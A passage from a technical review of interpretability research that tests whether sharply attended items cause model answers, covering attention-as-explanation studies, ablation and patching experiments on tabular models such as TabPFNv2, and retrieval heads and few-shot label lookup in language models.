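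The experiment illustrates why accuracy is a poor measure of how similar two methods' answers are. In a task that asks whether a person or a machine wrote a text, GPT-4o-mini is right 58% of the time with ten examples, and nearest neighbours is right 59% of the time. Yet their kappa over the full test sample is only 0.09, so their answers are almost unrelated. On news topics, where the retrieved examples are usually relevant, their kappa is 0.87.

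Narnoli and Surdeanu suggest that language models behave like these classifiers when the examples are relevant and otherwise rely on what they learned in training. In sentiment classification, for example, the three language models score 90–93% with ten examples, while nearest neighbours scores 72%. Across the six tasks, the correlation between relevance and GPT-4o-mini's agreement with nearest neighbours reaches 0.795 with twenty examples. With only six data points, this is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and they caution that they have not shown a causal link.

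Prompts in which the closest example has a minority label would make the comparison clearer, because copying that example and choosing the most common label would give different answers. Invented labels such as "foo" and "bar" would also keep the model from answering from the meaning of the label words.

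## Testing whether the sharp attention produces the answer

Even if a rule reproduces a model's answers, the sharply attended item may not have caused them. To test whether it did, researchers have to change the attention or the item and see whether the answer changes. A 2019 dispute about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions exposed several ways to misread such experiments.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

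Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. The models they tested were mainly recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and then combine the resulting vectors with a single attention layer.

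Neither condition held consistently. Jain and Wallace first compared how words ranked by attention and by gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in each word. In a recurrent network, the average rank correlation (1 means complete agreement) was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the task. It was between 0.48 and 0.84 in a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer. The vector at each position in a recurrent network can contain information about the whole text, so a high weight on a position is not necessarily a high weight on the word there.

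For the second condition, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and left everything else unchanged. One model had judged a film review negative, with much of its attention on the word "waste". Shuffling the weights changed the predicted probability by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the prediction within 0.01, and they often found sets with very little overlap. These alternatives were only slightly harder to find when the largest original weight was high. The main exception was a task in which a few words in a medical record strongly indicated diabetes.

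In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the first result but rejected the inference from the second. The search picked new weights separately for each text, but a network learns its attention together with its other layers, so a trained attention layer might never produce those weights. Because a two-class model also reduces a long review to a single number, many different weightings are bound to give the same number.

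The second condition is also too strict for a model that copies labels. If the model copies label A from row 1 and row 2 also has label A, moving all the attention weight to row 2 leaves the answer unchanged, even though the original answer came from row 1. Shuffling the weights can therefore show that an item is replaceable, but not that the model made no use of it. Relabelling row 1 is a better test because a copied answer would change with the label.

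Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the learned weights were useful. They trained the recurrent model with uniform weights to see whether the task required attention. They also trained a simple network that processed each word separately and had to use weights taken from another model. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Task | Recurrent model, learned weights | Recurrent model, uniform weights | Simple network, learned weights | Simple network, uniform weights | Simple network, adversarial weights |
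|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.404 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.700 |
| Short film comments | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.812 | 0.592 |

The adversarial weights came from a recurrent model trained to make the same predictions as the original while attending differently. On three of the four tasks, the adversarial weights were much less useful to the simple network than the original weights, which suggests that the original weights identify informative words. On the anaemia task, the adversarial weights worked just as well. The later tests omitted two tasks on news topics because using uniform weights had lowered the recurrent model's score by less than one point on each.

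Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, came closer to testing a single item. In trained text classifiers with five or ten classes, they set the largest attention weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to one. As a control, they did the same with a randomly chosen item. Removing the top item usually changed the output more than removing the random one. But the two effects were often almost equal even when the top item's weight was 0.4 higher than the random item's, and a clear difference appeared only when the top weight was very high.

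Removing the top item left the predicted class unchanged in the vast majority of texts. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences in a document may each be enough to identify its topic. They also removed items in order of importance until the prediction changed. In 10 of 16 models, ranking items by gradient took fewer removals than ranking them by attention for more than half of the texts. Ranking by attention still usually did better than ranking at random.

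These studies showed that the first step is to check whether a model needs its attention, though they did not settle whether attention explains predictions in general. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) reports that text classifiers performed about as well with uniform attention, and warns that conclusions drawn from these classifiers may not hold for tasks such as translation. In a transformer, attention is the only way to move information between positions, so the model as a whole needs it, but it may not need the sharp attention of one particular layer.

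### Different weights with exactly the same output

Some changes to a head's attention weights leave its output unchanged. If each value vector has $d_v$ entries, keeping the output fixed imposes at most $d_v$ linear conditions on the $n$ weights, and requiring the weights to sum to one adds another. That leaves at least $n-d_v-1$ independent directions in which the weights can change. TabPFNv2 divides vectors of 192 entries among six heads, so $d_v=32$. With 1,000 labelled rows, there are at least 967 such directions.

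Sharp attention limits how far the weights can change without changing the output, because no weight can fall below zero and most are already close to it. For example, suppose that in some direction the top item's value has a component of 1 and every other value has a component between −0.2 and 0.2. With a weight of 0.925 on the top item, the output in that direction is at least 0.91. If different weights give the same output, with weight $b$ on the top item, then $b+0.2(1-b)\ge 0.91$, so $b$ must be at least about 0.89.

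If another row has nearly the same value vector, however, attention weight can move between the two with little effect on the head's output. This could easily happen at a layer that mainly passes on labels, since all rows of a class may have similar values there. We could then tell from the output which class the head read, but not which row.

### Flattening the attention

Biloš and colleagues gave every labelled row the same attention weight at layer 9 of TabPFNv2, and accuracy on ten classification tables fell from 0.874 to 0.488. Unlike Wiegreffe and Pinter, they did not retrain the model, so the result shows that this trained model relies on its layer-9 attention pattern. A model trained with uniform attention at that layer might have learned another way to classify the rows.

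The uniform-attention test can't distinguish copying one row's label from taking an attention-weighted vote. The drop is about what we'd expect from a vote. With equal weights, each class's total is its share of the rows, so the most common class always wins, which would be right 50% of the time on average over the full set of 49 tables. But copying would fail in much the same way, because uniform weights replace the copied label with a mixture of all the labels.

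Shuffling the weights among the rows would be more informative because it preserves their sharpness. Suppose 70% of a table's rows belong to one class and the same rearrangement is applied in every head. A model that copies from one row would then copy from a random row and be right 58% of the time ($0.7^2+0.3^2$). A majority vote among five random rows would be right about 63% of the time, and a vote over all rows 70%. Accuracy after shuffling would therefore roughly indicate how many rows the model reads.

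Layer 9 matters less in the regression version of TabPFNv2. Flattening its attention lowered $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target that the model explains, from 0.789 to 0.585 on ten tables. Biloš and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to attention that was already close to uniform, but that explanation is incomplete. If the predictions were just layer-9 averages of the known values, uniform attention would give every new row the same prediction, and $R^2$ would fall to about zero. Because 74% of the original $R^2$ remained, much of the information must reach the output through other layers.

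In TabICLv2's classifier, flattening one layer has little effect, but flattening many has a large one:

| Layers with uniform attention | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|
| First | 2.3 |
| Last | 0.2 |
| First three | 5.2 |
| Last three | 5.8 |
| First six | 7.3 |
| Last six | 12.5 |
| All twelve | 29.0 |

Flattening all twelve layers lowers accuracy by more than the combined drops from flattening each half separately, so each half can partly make up for the other. Biloš and colleagues also state that flattening any two neighbouring layers changed accuracy by less than a point on at least 46 of the 49 tables. This cannot be right for the first two layers, where the median drop was 1.3 points.

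With all twelve layers flattened, TabICLv2 is right 57% of the time, but a linear probe on the vectors entering those layers is right 81% of the time. The uniform averages evidently disrupt class information that was already present, so the 29-point loss overstates how much the selective attention contributes.

Attention can be essential without being sharp. In TabICLv2's regression version, attention is close to uniform at every layer, yet making it exactly uniform at the first of the last twelve layers cut $R^2$ from 0.805 to 0.029. Doing the same at the second of these layers cut $R^2$ to 0.187, while doing so at the fourth or any later layer left it at 0.64 or higher.

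Small differences in weight can add up to a strong signal over many rows. Suppose a table has two equally common classes and a head gives each row of one class 1.5 times the weight of each row of the other. The weighted vote is then 60% to 40%, but the attention entropy is only 0.02 nats below its maximum.

### Removing heads, MLPs and layers

Biloš and colleagues removed the output of one head at a time from TabPFNv2 on ten tables. At layer 9, removing the most important head for each table lowered the score by 3.9 points on average and by 17.3 points in the worst case. Averaged across tables, removing head 0 lowered the score by 3.1 points, and removing heads 1, 2 and 3 lowered it by 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3 points respectively. Removing head 4 or head 5 made no measurable difference to the average.

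These six losses add up to 4.7 points, while flattening all six heads together lowers accuracy by 38.6 points. The heads can therefore largely replace one another, although they may not read the same row. If each head added equal support for the right label, removing one would take away a sixth of the support and rarely change the answer. The change in the label's log-probability would be a more sensitive measure than accuracy.

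A head's vote also doesn't reliably show how much the model's accuracy depends on that head. On the diabetes table, the votes of heads 3 and 5 closely tracked the model's probabilities, yet removing either head had almost no effect on average accuracy. Removing head 4, whose votes opposed the model's answers on some tables, had similarly little effect, so the test doesn't suggest that the model uses those opposing votes to improve its answers.

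Gupta and colleagues removed individual heads from TabPFN-2.5. Two heads in the first layer were about equally sharp: both had a normalised entropy of 0.22 on one synthetic dataset, and they had 0.22 and 0.24 on the other. On the first dataset, removing one of them changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, the largest effect of any head at any layer, while removing the other had almost no effect. The experiment shows that equally sharp heads in the same layer can differ greatly in importance, but it doesn't test retrieval of a labelled row, because these heads attend to groups of columns.

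The layer where a head is sharpest can also differ from the layer where it matters most. The more important head had its lowest entropy at layer 6 on both datasets. Removing it had the greatest effect at layer 0 on the simpler dataset and at layer 16 on the other.

Biloš and colleagues replaced each layer of Mitra v1 in turn with one that passed its input on unchanged. Removing the first layer in this way lowered the score by 15.8 points, but removing any other layer lowered it by at most about 2. This was true even of layer 9, whose vote closely tracks the model's probabilities, so an accurate vote doesn't imply that the model needs that layer. Neighbouring layers with about equally accurate votes may compensate when layer 9 is missing.

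Mitra does need attention between rows in at least one layer. When Biloš and colleagues removed it from every layer, accuracy on the balance-scale table fell from 0.954 to 0.080. Two of that table's classes each have 46% of the rows and the third has 8%, so the damaged model was probably choosing the rarest class every time. Accuracy after such a severe intervention depends on which answer the damaged model gives by default.

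Removing MLPs gives apparently contradictory results for TabPFNv2. In one experiment, disabling the MLP in any single layer cut accuracy to about 0.415 on ten tables, slightly worse than flattening the attention at layer 9. In the retrained-probe experiment described earlier, removing an MLP had little effect on the probe except at layers 0, 5, 6 and, to a lesser extent, 7 and 9. The probe also lost 1.5 and 2.9 points when the MLPs in layers 10 and 11, respectively, were removed, although it was supposedly at layer 9, which later layers cannot affect. Losses of that size may therefore be noise.

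The two experiments measure different things because a retrained probe can adapt to a new format, but the model's later layers can't. With the layer-9 MLP disabled, the score of a probe trained on the intact model fell from 0.780 to 0.451, while a retrained probe lost only about 6 points on a smaller set of tables. Probes find little usable class information before layer 9, so that layer's attention probably brings it in, and the MLP puts it into a form that later layers can use.

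Together with the uniform-attention test, this is good evidence that TabPFNv2's classifier needs the attention at layer 9 but that it isn't enough by itself. This evidence doesn't establish that the necessary information comes from one row.

### Tests that cannot identify the readout

Activation patching, which Gupta and colleagues used to find the answer position in TabPFN-2.5, copies part of an intact run's internal state into a corrupted run and measures

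$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{intact}-\text{corrupted}} .$$

A recovery of 1 means the patch completely restored the original result. Biloš and colleagues got a recovery of exactly 1 at layers 0, 5 and 9 of TabPFNv2, whether they had shuffled the labels or disabled the first MLP. Gupta and colleagues got about 100% recovery at every layer of TabPFN-2.5 and took this as a sign that information is widely distributed.

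Both results follow from the method. If the patch replaces the whole state after a layer, every later layer receives the same input as in the intact run and so produces the same output. This would happen whether the model copied one row, took a vote or used class averages.

The one exception in the tests by Biloš and colleagues came from restoring TabICLv2's compressed row vectors. This recovered only 4% of the accuracy lost to shuffled labels, because the model adds the labels after that point. In three other cases, the corruption had not reduced TabICLv2's accuracy (0.892 against 0.891), so the reported recovery of 1 is meaningless.

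Patching a smaller part can be informative, but the result is harder to interpret. When Gupta and colleagues restored single heads in their more complex dataset, two late heads moved the prediction further from the intact result, by 25.5% and 18.5% of the original gap. This may be because a head's intact output doesn't fit with the corrupted state around it.

Shuffling all the labels reduces TabPFNv2's accuracy from 0.874 to 0.497 and TabICLv2's from 0.891 to 0.502. This confirms that both models use the labels in the table, but it doesn't distinguish copying from voting or class averages either, because all three depend on those labels.

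Biloš and colleagues designed a more targeted attack, hub poisoning, which changes the labels of the 15% of rows that are most often among other rows' nearest neighbours. They expected this to corrupt TabPFNv2's vote in particular. The results below cover 24 tables and include XGBoost (a method that combines many decision trees) and a small neural network trained on each altered table.

| Method | Accuracy lost (points) | 95% interval |
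|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 3.9 | 2.2 to 5.7 |
| TabICLv2 | 3.3 | 1.9 to 4.8 |
| Mitra v1.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 to 4.0 |
| XGBoost | 4.8 | 3.4 to 6.1 |
| Small neural network | 2.8 | 1.6 to 4.0 |

Under hub poisoning, TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 lost more than the small neural network, which Biloš and colleagues interpret as a specific weakness of the two models' readouts. But TabICLv2, whose answers match a class-average rule, lost nearly as much as TabPFNv2, and XGBoost, which doesn't use attention, lost more than either. Hub poisoning therefore doesn't show whether a model uses a vote or class averages.

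The size of the accuracy loss is evidence about whether the model copies labels. If it copied each answer from the label of one row, and relied on the altered rows at least as often as on others, about 15% of the copied labels would be wrong. On two-class tables, accuracy would then fall from 88% to about 77%, allowing for the few wrong answers that would become right. The observed drop is only about a third as large.

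This is indirect evidence that TabPFNv2's answers usually draw on several rows. The altered rows were central in the model's representation, but Biloš and colleagues did not choose them by the attention they received from new rows. Nguyen and colleagues found that labels also influence where tabular models attend, so TabPFNv2 may give less weight to a row whose label conflicts with its neighbours' labels.

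### Low entropy and correct answers

Ostmeier and colleagues found a link between sharp attention and correct answers in language models, which could be read as support for a causal role for sharpness. Their entropy-based score was the best training-free method on the three Qwen3 models they tested, but other methods did better on a Gemma model and a Llama model.

They also followed a small language model through five stages of its training. When the model became better at a trivia question, its attention became slightly sharper on that question than on others, by an average of 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training may sharpen attention and improve answers without the sharper attention causing the better answers. The sharpness score also includes heads that attend to a sink, so it is not evidence that a late head copied a relevant item.

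Attention entropy can correlate fairly strongly with performance yet have only a small causal role. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied tasks in which a language model must track a changing state over many steps. The correlation between entropy and performance ranged from −0.68 to −0.74, but entropy rose by only 0.023 bits per step from a typical level of 4.2 bits, or about 0.5%. In their model of how errors accumulate, that increase accounts for about 11% of the required growth in errors. They attribute the rest to declining attention to the relevant tokens, which they did not measure separately.

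### Testing one item at a time

A direct test must change the item that receives the most attention. In TabPFNv2, different heads and columns may attend to different rows, so researchers must first define the top row, for example as the one with the largest total weight over the six heads at the label position. They can then relabel that row, delete it or hide all the others. The table shows what each readout predicts if the top row has label A and the next has label B.

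| Change | Copying from the top row | Vote spread over many rows | Class averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel the top row as B | Answer changes to B | Probabilities shift slightly | Averages shift slightly |
| Delete the top row | Answer changes to B if the next row takes over | Probabilities shift slightly | Averages shift slightly |
| Hide all other rows at the readout layer | Answer and confidence stay the same | Answer becomes A, with more confidence | Little change if the averages formed earlier |

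A vote in which one row has nearly all the weight would behave like copying in these tests and would also be a single-item readout.

Relabelling is the most informative change, but researchers need three runs to separate the new label's direct effect from any shift in attention:

1. Run the model on the original table.
2. Run it again with only the top row's label changed, and save that row's value vectors at the readout layer.
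3. Repeat the original run, but use the saved value vectors for that row when the query attends to it.

The attention weights at the readout layer are the same in the first and third runs, so any change in the answer must come from what the query received from that one row. If relabelling the row in the table changes the answer but replacing its value vectors does not, the row's influence probably passes through other layers.

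For numerical targets, the size of the change helps distinguish copying from averaging. Raising the top row's value by one unit should raise a copied prediction by about one unit, and a weighted average with fixed weights by that row's weight. The regression version of TabPFNv2 has a mean max weight of about 0.26 at layer 9, so a weighted average there would rise by about a quarter of a unit.

Deleting the top row requires more care because it changes the other rows' weights. If their scores stay the same, each remaining weight $a_i$ becomes $a_i/(1-p)$, where $p$ was the top row's weight. When $p$ is 0.925, a second row with a weight of 0.04 rises to 0.53, more than half the total. If the second row's weight is 0.01, it rises only to 0.13, and the head's output is a mixture of rows. An unchanged answer is uninformative if the top two rows have the same label, so the test should use queries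 where their labels differ.

Hiding the other rows tests whether the top row is sufficient to produce the answer, but only if the researcher hides them at the readout layer alone. If the top row is the only labelled row in the table, the model has only one label available and would probably predict it under any readout. Confidence is a better measure than the predicted class here, because a vote among the rows can also favour the top row's class.

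Each change needs two controls. The first makes the same change to a random labelled row, to measure how much the answer varies when any row changes. The second makes it to a row that has the same label as the top row and is equally similar to the query, but receives little attention. If relabelling this row changes the answer as often as relabelling the top row does, the model depends on similar rows in general, not especially on the one that receives the most attention.

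Serrano and Smith ran a version of the deletion test with a random control, but they removed words or sentences from the attention layer of text classifiers and did not relabel anything. Biloš and colleagues did not relabel or delete TabPFNv2's most attended row, so their interventions don't show whether its answers depend on one row.

The missing experiment would take about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Biloš and colleagues report that TabPFNv2 takes about one second per query on their hardware, and making three changes to each of three rows, for 100 queries from each of the 49 tables, would take 44,100 runs.

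## Single-item retrieval in language models

In some language-model tasks, only one item in the input can supply the answer, such as a password hidden in a long text. Researchers know in advance which item that is, so they can look for heads that attend to it, disable them and check whether the model still finds the password. They have also changed individual examples in few-shot prompts, which is close to the relabelling test still missing for TabPFNv2.

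### Induction heads and retrieval heads

An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If "A B" occurred earlier and the text now ends in "A", the head attends to the earlier "B" and makes "B" more likely to come next. Olsson and colleagues described these heads in 2022.

In 2024, Wenhao Wu and colleagues introduced retrieval heads, which copy information from far back in a long text. They used needle-in-a-haystack tests, which hide a short passage (the needle) in a long irrelevant text and then ask about it. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, give a version of Wu and colleagues' score for a single generated token:

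$$S_h=\mathbf{1}\left[\,i^*\in\text{needle and } x_{i^*}=\hat y\,\right],\qquad i^*=\arg\max_i a_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $\hat y$ is the token that the model generates. A head scores 1 if its top-weighted token lies in the needle and is also the token generated. The original score covers the whole answer and divides by the needle's length. Averaging it over many tests gives a fixed ranking of heads.

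Because the top-weighted token has to be in the needle, a head that attends mainly to a sink scores zero. But a head can score high without sharp attention. In a text of 10,000 tokens, a head that gives the right token a weight of 0.02 and every other token less still scores 1, although 98% of its attention is elsewhere.

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) used a simpler score that only checks whether the token with the highest attention weight is in the needle. By this measure, 4–9% of the heads in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were retrieval heads. In OLMo-2-7B, disabling all 87 retrieval heads reduced recall of a random five-character code from 100% to zero, while disabling 87 random heads had no effect.

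However, which heads count as retrieval heads depends heavily on the method. Bayram also ranked heads by how strongly the answer's own tokens attended to the needle. Only 22% of the heads that either method selected in Qwen2.5-7B were selected by both. The masking result is therefore good evidence that the set as a whole matters, but weak evidence about any particular head.

Retrieval heads can occur in early layers as well as late ones. In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected the 16 heads of Llama-3.1-8B that gave the most attention to the answer's location in a long text. These heads were spread from layer 2 to layer 27 of 32, and the top two were both in layer 2. They mostly matched tokens in the question with tokens in the text, much as induction heads do. One likely reason some were so early is that Ma and colleagues measured attention from the words of the question, not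 from the position where the model produces its answer. An early head can locate a passage that shares words with the question long before the model reads out an answer.

### Different heads at different steps

The set of active heads changes as a model writes its answer, and a fixed ranking doesn't show how much. Lin and colleagues hid random identification strings in long texts and applied the score to every generated token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads scored 1 at each step, but 238 did so at least once. Of the heads active at either of two consecutive steps, on average only 28% were active at both.

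They also compared the active heads with fixed lists of the highest-ranked heads. The overlap, the number of shared heads divided by the number on either list, was 0.35 for the top 20 and fell to 0.12 for the top 100. These figures imply that the active heads come from a somewhat larger fixed pool, although Lin and colleagues conclude that they do not simply do so. A set of 13 heads can have an overlap of at most 0.13 with a list of 100. The measured value of 0.1236 means that, on average, at least 12.4 of the 13 active heads were in the top 100, so nearly all of them came from the same tenth of the model's heads even though they varied from step to step.

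To test whether the active heads matter, Lin and colleagues ran each step once to find them, disabled them, and generated the token again. Accuracy fell to almost zero, a much larger drop than from disabling the same number of top-ranked or random heads. As they disabled more of the active heads, up to seven of the top 20 took over, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time they had disabled 20 heads.

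Part of this difference comes from how the comparison is defined. The active heads are by definition attending to the token the model is about to produce, while a fixed list includes heads that are idle at that step. The result still distinguishes attention concentrated on one item from retrieval concentrated in one head. At each step the model copies one token, so it reads a single item, but it uses about a dozen heads to do so.

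### Pointing to an item and passing on its content

In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured where a head attends separately from what it passes on, because the two can differ. They studied four models that process both text and images. Each prompt contained several photographs and a question about one of them, such as the photograph of a zebra.

They defined two kinds of head:

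- A pointer head gives the right photograph more attention than any other photograph in the prompt.
- A writer head has an output from which a small trained classifier can identify the right photograph among 1,200.

The best pointer head in each model chose the right photograph 87–92% of the time, compared with 18% by chance. On a separate benchmark with ten photographs per question, a single pointer head was right 79–84% of the time, while the widely used image search model CLIP was right 57% of the time. The best writer heads identified the photograph 47–60% of the time.

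Only 35 to 47 heads were in the top 100 on both measures. Each model has 1,152 heads, so two random lists of 100 would share about nine. The two measures are therefore related, but many heads that attend to the right photograph are not among those whose output best identifies it.

Park and colleagues then set the outputs of selected heads to zero while the model processed the question. Disabling heads on both lists lowered accuracy most consistently. Disabling heads only on the pointer list had a smaller and less regular effect, and disabling those only on the writer list did little more than disabling random heads. This suggests that a head has to both point and write to matter. But the heads on both lists may also be the strongest pointers, which could partly explain the difference.

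The weak effect of the writer-only heads shows that the model may not use the information in a head's output. Even the median head's output identified the right photograph 8–10% of the time, about a hundred times more often than chance. The best heads of both kinds were in the middle layers, not the last ones.

### Retrieval without literal copying

Wu and colleagues' score also misses heads that retrieve an answer without attending to the answer word. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives an example in which a passage links a character called Yuki to the Eiffel Tower, and the answer to the question is "Yuki". A head can attend to "Eiffel Tower" and still raise the logit for "Yuki", because earlier layers and the head's own matrices can transform what it reads.

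LOCOS applies the signed contribution, introduced earlier to detect copy suppression, to the logit of the correct token. The score adds up the contributions of the tokens in the needle and subtracts the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the surrounding text. The subtraction removes any boost that a head gives the correct token regardless of where it attends.

Gema and colleagues ranked heads in six models and replaced the queries of the top-ranked heads with an average query, so that these heads could no longer respond to the question. The table shows ROUGE-L scores for Qwen3-8B on questions that require more than literal copying. ROUGE-L compares the wording of the output with that of the correct answer and has a maximum of 1.

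| Heads disabled in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Top 5 by LOCOS | 0.321 |
| Top 50 by LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Top 50 by Wu and colleagues' score | 0.292 |
| Random heads (up to 50) | 0.358–0.402 |

The same intervention left arithmetic and recall of well-known facts close to normal, so it did not break the model in general. Disabling heads that raised the right answer's logit mainly from outside the needle did no harm, so removing just any support for the right word does not have the same effect.

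It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from measuring the output. Gema and colleagues built a control that still compared the needle with the surrounding text but used only attention weights. Disabling its top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B lowered ROUGE-L to 0.148, much closer to the LOCOS result than to the older score's result. In Gemma-3-27B the control did better than LOCOS, with ROUGE-L at 0.118 after disabling its top 20 heads, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Comparing the needle with the rest of the text accounts for much of the gain, and measuring outputs makes the method more reliable across models.

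In several models, the top LOCOS heads are concentrated in the late layers. The score favours late heads because it ignores effects that pass through later layers. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by patching instead, the top ten were again mostly in the upper layers, but only two or three were the same heads. The evidence for where these heads are is therefore stronger than the evidence for which heads they are.

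### Copying a name in the late layers

Copying a name from a short prompt is one of the simplest forms of single-item retrieval. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied it in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. They put 100 names into five short prompts, such as one that introduces Einstein as a friend and asks for the friend's name.

To find which layers copy the name, they transferred internal vectors between runs so that the answer position could read the name only within a chosen window of 8, 10 or 12 layers. Windows in the first half of the model never produced the name. Success peaked around layer 20, dropped around layer 24 and rose again near the end. The best 12-layer windows restored almost all the answers. Blocking attention to the name caused the most failures when done in the same two groups of layers, around layer 20 and near the end.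 This is good evidence that late layers copy the name. However, the window test covered only one-token names and left out cases in which the setup had already led to a wrong name.

The other words in the prompt also mattered. He and colleagues stopped them from attending to the name but still let the answer position attend to everything. Almost half the time, the model then gave a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompts, it often gave a wrong name or none, because the answer position's own attention to the name had dropped sharply. Restoring that attention to its original level corrected nearly all of these errors.

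The surrounding words mostly do not store the name. When the answer position could attend to them but not to the name, the model almost always failed. It did somewhat better when the name was followed by a correct and specific description, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", but a wrong description or the vague "a human" made little difference. The content of the answer therefore comes from one item, while other items affect how strongly the model attends to that item and whether it reproduces its exact wording.

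### Few-shot classification as a lookup by class

Few-shot prompts are harder to interpret because several examples can support the same answer. Gao and Gao traced the whole path from the examples to the answer in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, using the prompts described at the beginning, where each sentence has an invented label such as "foo" or "bar". Their main measure is the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. The figures below are for Qwen3-4B unless stated otherwise.

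Each label token works as a memory slot whose key is the class of the sentence before it and whose value is the label. To separate the effects of keys and values, Gao and Gao changed a prompt, then copied only the keys or only the values at the label tokens from the changed prompt into a run of the original. The table shows how changing the whole prompt, or copying only the keys or values of the eight sharpest heads, affects the margin in nats.

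| Change to the prompt | Whole change | Values only | Keys only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange "foo" and "bar" throughout | −7.18 | −2.16 | +0.56 |
| Replace one sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | +0.10 | −0.55 |

The labels affect the answer through the values, and the sentences affect it through the keys. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the answer depends little on anything about the sentence other than its class.

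Copying both keys and values at every layer is bound to reproduce the label exchange, as with the full-state patching described earlier. Copying only the values in layers 21–29 is more informative, and accounted for 86% of the effect.

The heads that write each sentence's class into its slot are in layers 10–23, and none accounts for more than 5% of the effect. Two heads in layers 22 and 23 contribute much of the representation of the new sentence's class at the answer position. Copying their outputs from a prompt whose query belongs to the other class produced 40% of the change in the answer.

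About ninety reader heads in the upper layers then compare the query's class with the keys and pass on the labels of the matching slots. Disabling twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while disabling twenty random heads in the same layers changed it by 0.02. Disabling any single reader lowered it by no more than 0.09 nats.

### When no label repeats

The late-layer heads that read out a retrieved item do not always do so. The model gives the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. Retrieval depends on whether any label in the prompt has occurred twice. A label that occurs only once can still be retrieved if other labels repeat.

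Sixteen heads in layers 1–9 detect repeated labels, and later heads combine their signals into one direction in the residual stream at the answer position. Without that signal, the readers attend mainly to the first token, which acts as their sink. When Gao and Gao added the direction to prompts with no repeated label, the sink's score in three readers fell by between 1.75 and 3.65 relative to the matching slot's, which reduced its relative weight by a factor of 6 to 38. The sink's value still carries some information, since replacing it with one from another prompt worsened performance by 1.50 nats.

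This default varies between models. Llama still produced one of the labels for 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen. The default also depends on training. In small transformers that Gao and Gao trained from scratch, the repeat signal developed only when relying on labels that never repeated led to wrong answers. A general language model may have learned this signal because most text with an arrow or a colon is not a list of labelled examples.

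The readers' attention scores are 0.5 to 0.85 higher for the last slot than for the first. The 24 heads that Gao and Gao call brakes offset this bias by lowering the most recent label's score. The correction is imperfect, because reordering the examples shifted the margin by more than 1 nat on half of the prompts, which is more than the average margin of 0.68.

### How readers divide their attention

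If all matching slots have the same score, the softmax gives a formula for a reader's total attention to them:

$$m=\frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L}+(N-n)+R}.$$

Here $n$ of the $N$ slots match the query's class, $L$ is how much higher a matching slot scores than a non-matching one, and $R$ is the combined term for the sink and all other tokens. Gao and Gao fitted the constants for each head on prompts with 12 examples in two to six classes. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured attention for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. With the same constants, it predicted attention in prompts with one slot per class with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

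The prediction failed on prompts with 18 examples. The median errors rose to 0.15 and 0.13, and more than 90% of heads gave the matching slots less attention than predicted. Gao and Gao found that each head's attention to the sink stayed nearly constant, as did its total attention to the matching slots, so additional matching slots mostly split the same attention into smaller shares.

| Reader | Matching slots | Attention to all of them | Average per slot |
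|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpest readers | 2 | about 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Sharpest readers | 6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.10–0.13 |
| Head 11 in layer 29 | 6 | 0.18 | 0.030 |
| Head 11 in layer 29 | 9 | 0.19 | 0.021 |

The total is only roughly fixed, since it grows as the number of matching slots rises from two to six, then levels off. With an ordinary softmax and unchanged scores, the total would keep growing, because each new matching slot would take some weight from the sink. The scores must therefore change as the prompt gets longer. Gao and Gao describe this pattern but have no explanation for it.

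These readers would not look sharp by the measures used for TabPFNv2. Some of the sharpest give the sink about 0.35 of their attention, which is more than any single label gets when six slots match. Suppose a reader gives 0.36 of its attention to the sink, splits 0.6 equally among six matching slots, and splits the remaining 0.04 equally among six others. Its entropy is 1.95 nats, the same as if it spread its attention equally over about seven items, even though it selects the right class almost perfectly.

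### Why so many heads

No head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer's logit, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads. A change of 1.3 nats between two prompts requires at least four, because a head can go from supporting a label by 0.2 to opposing it by 0.2. The average margin on their prompts with 12 examples was 0.68 nats, which four heads could also produce. In practice, many more heads contribute to the change when the query switches class, with 14 accounting for half of it and 46 for 80%.

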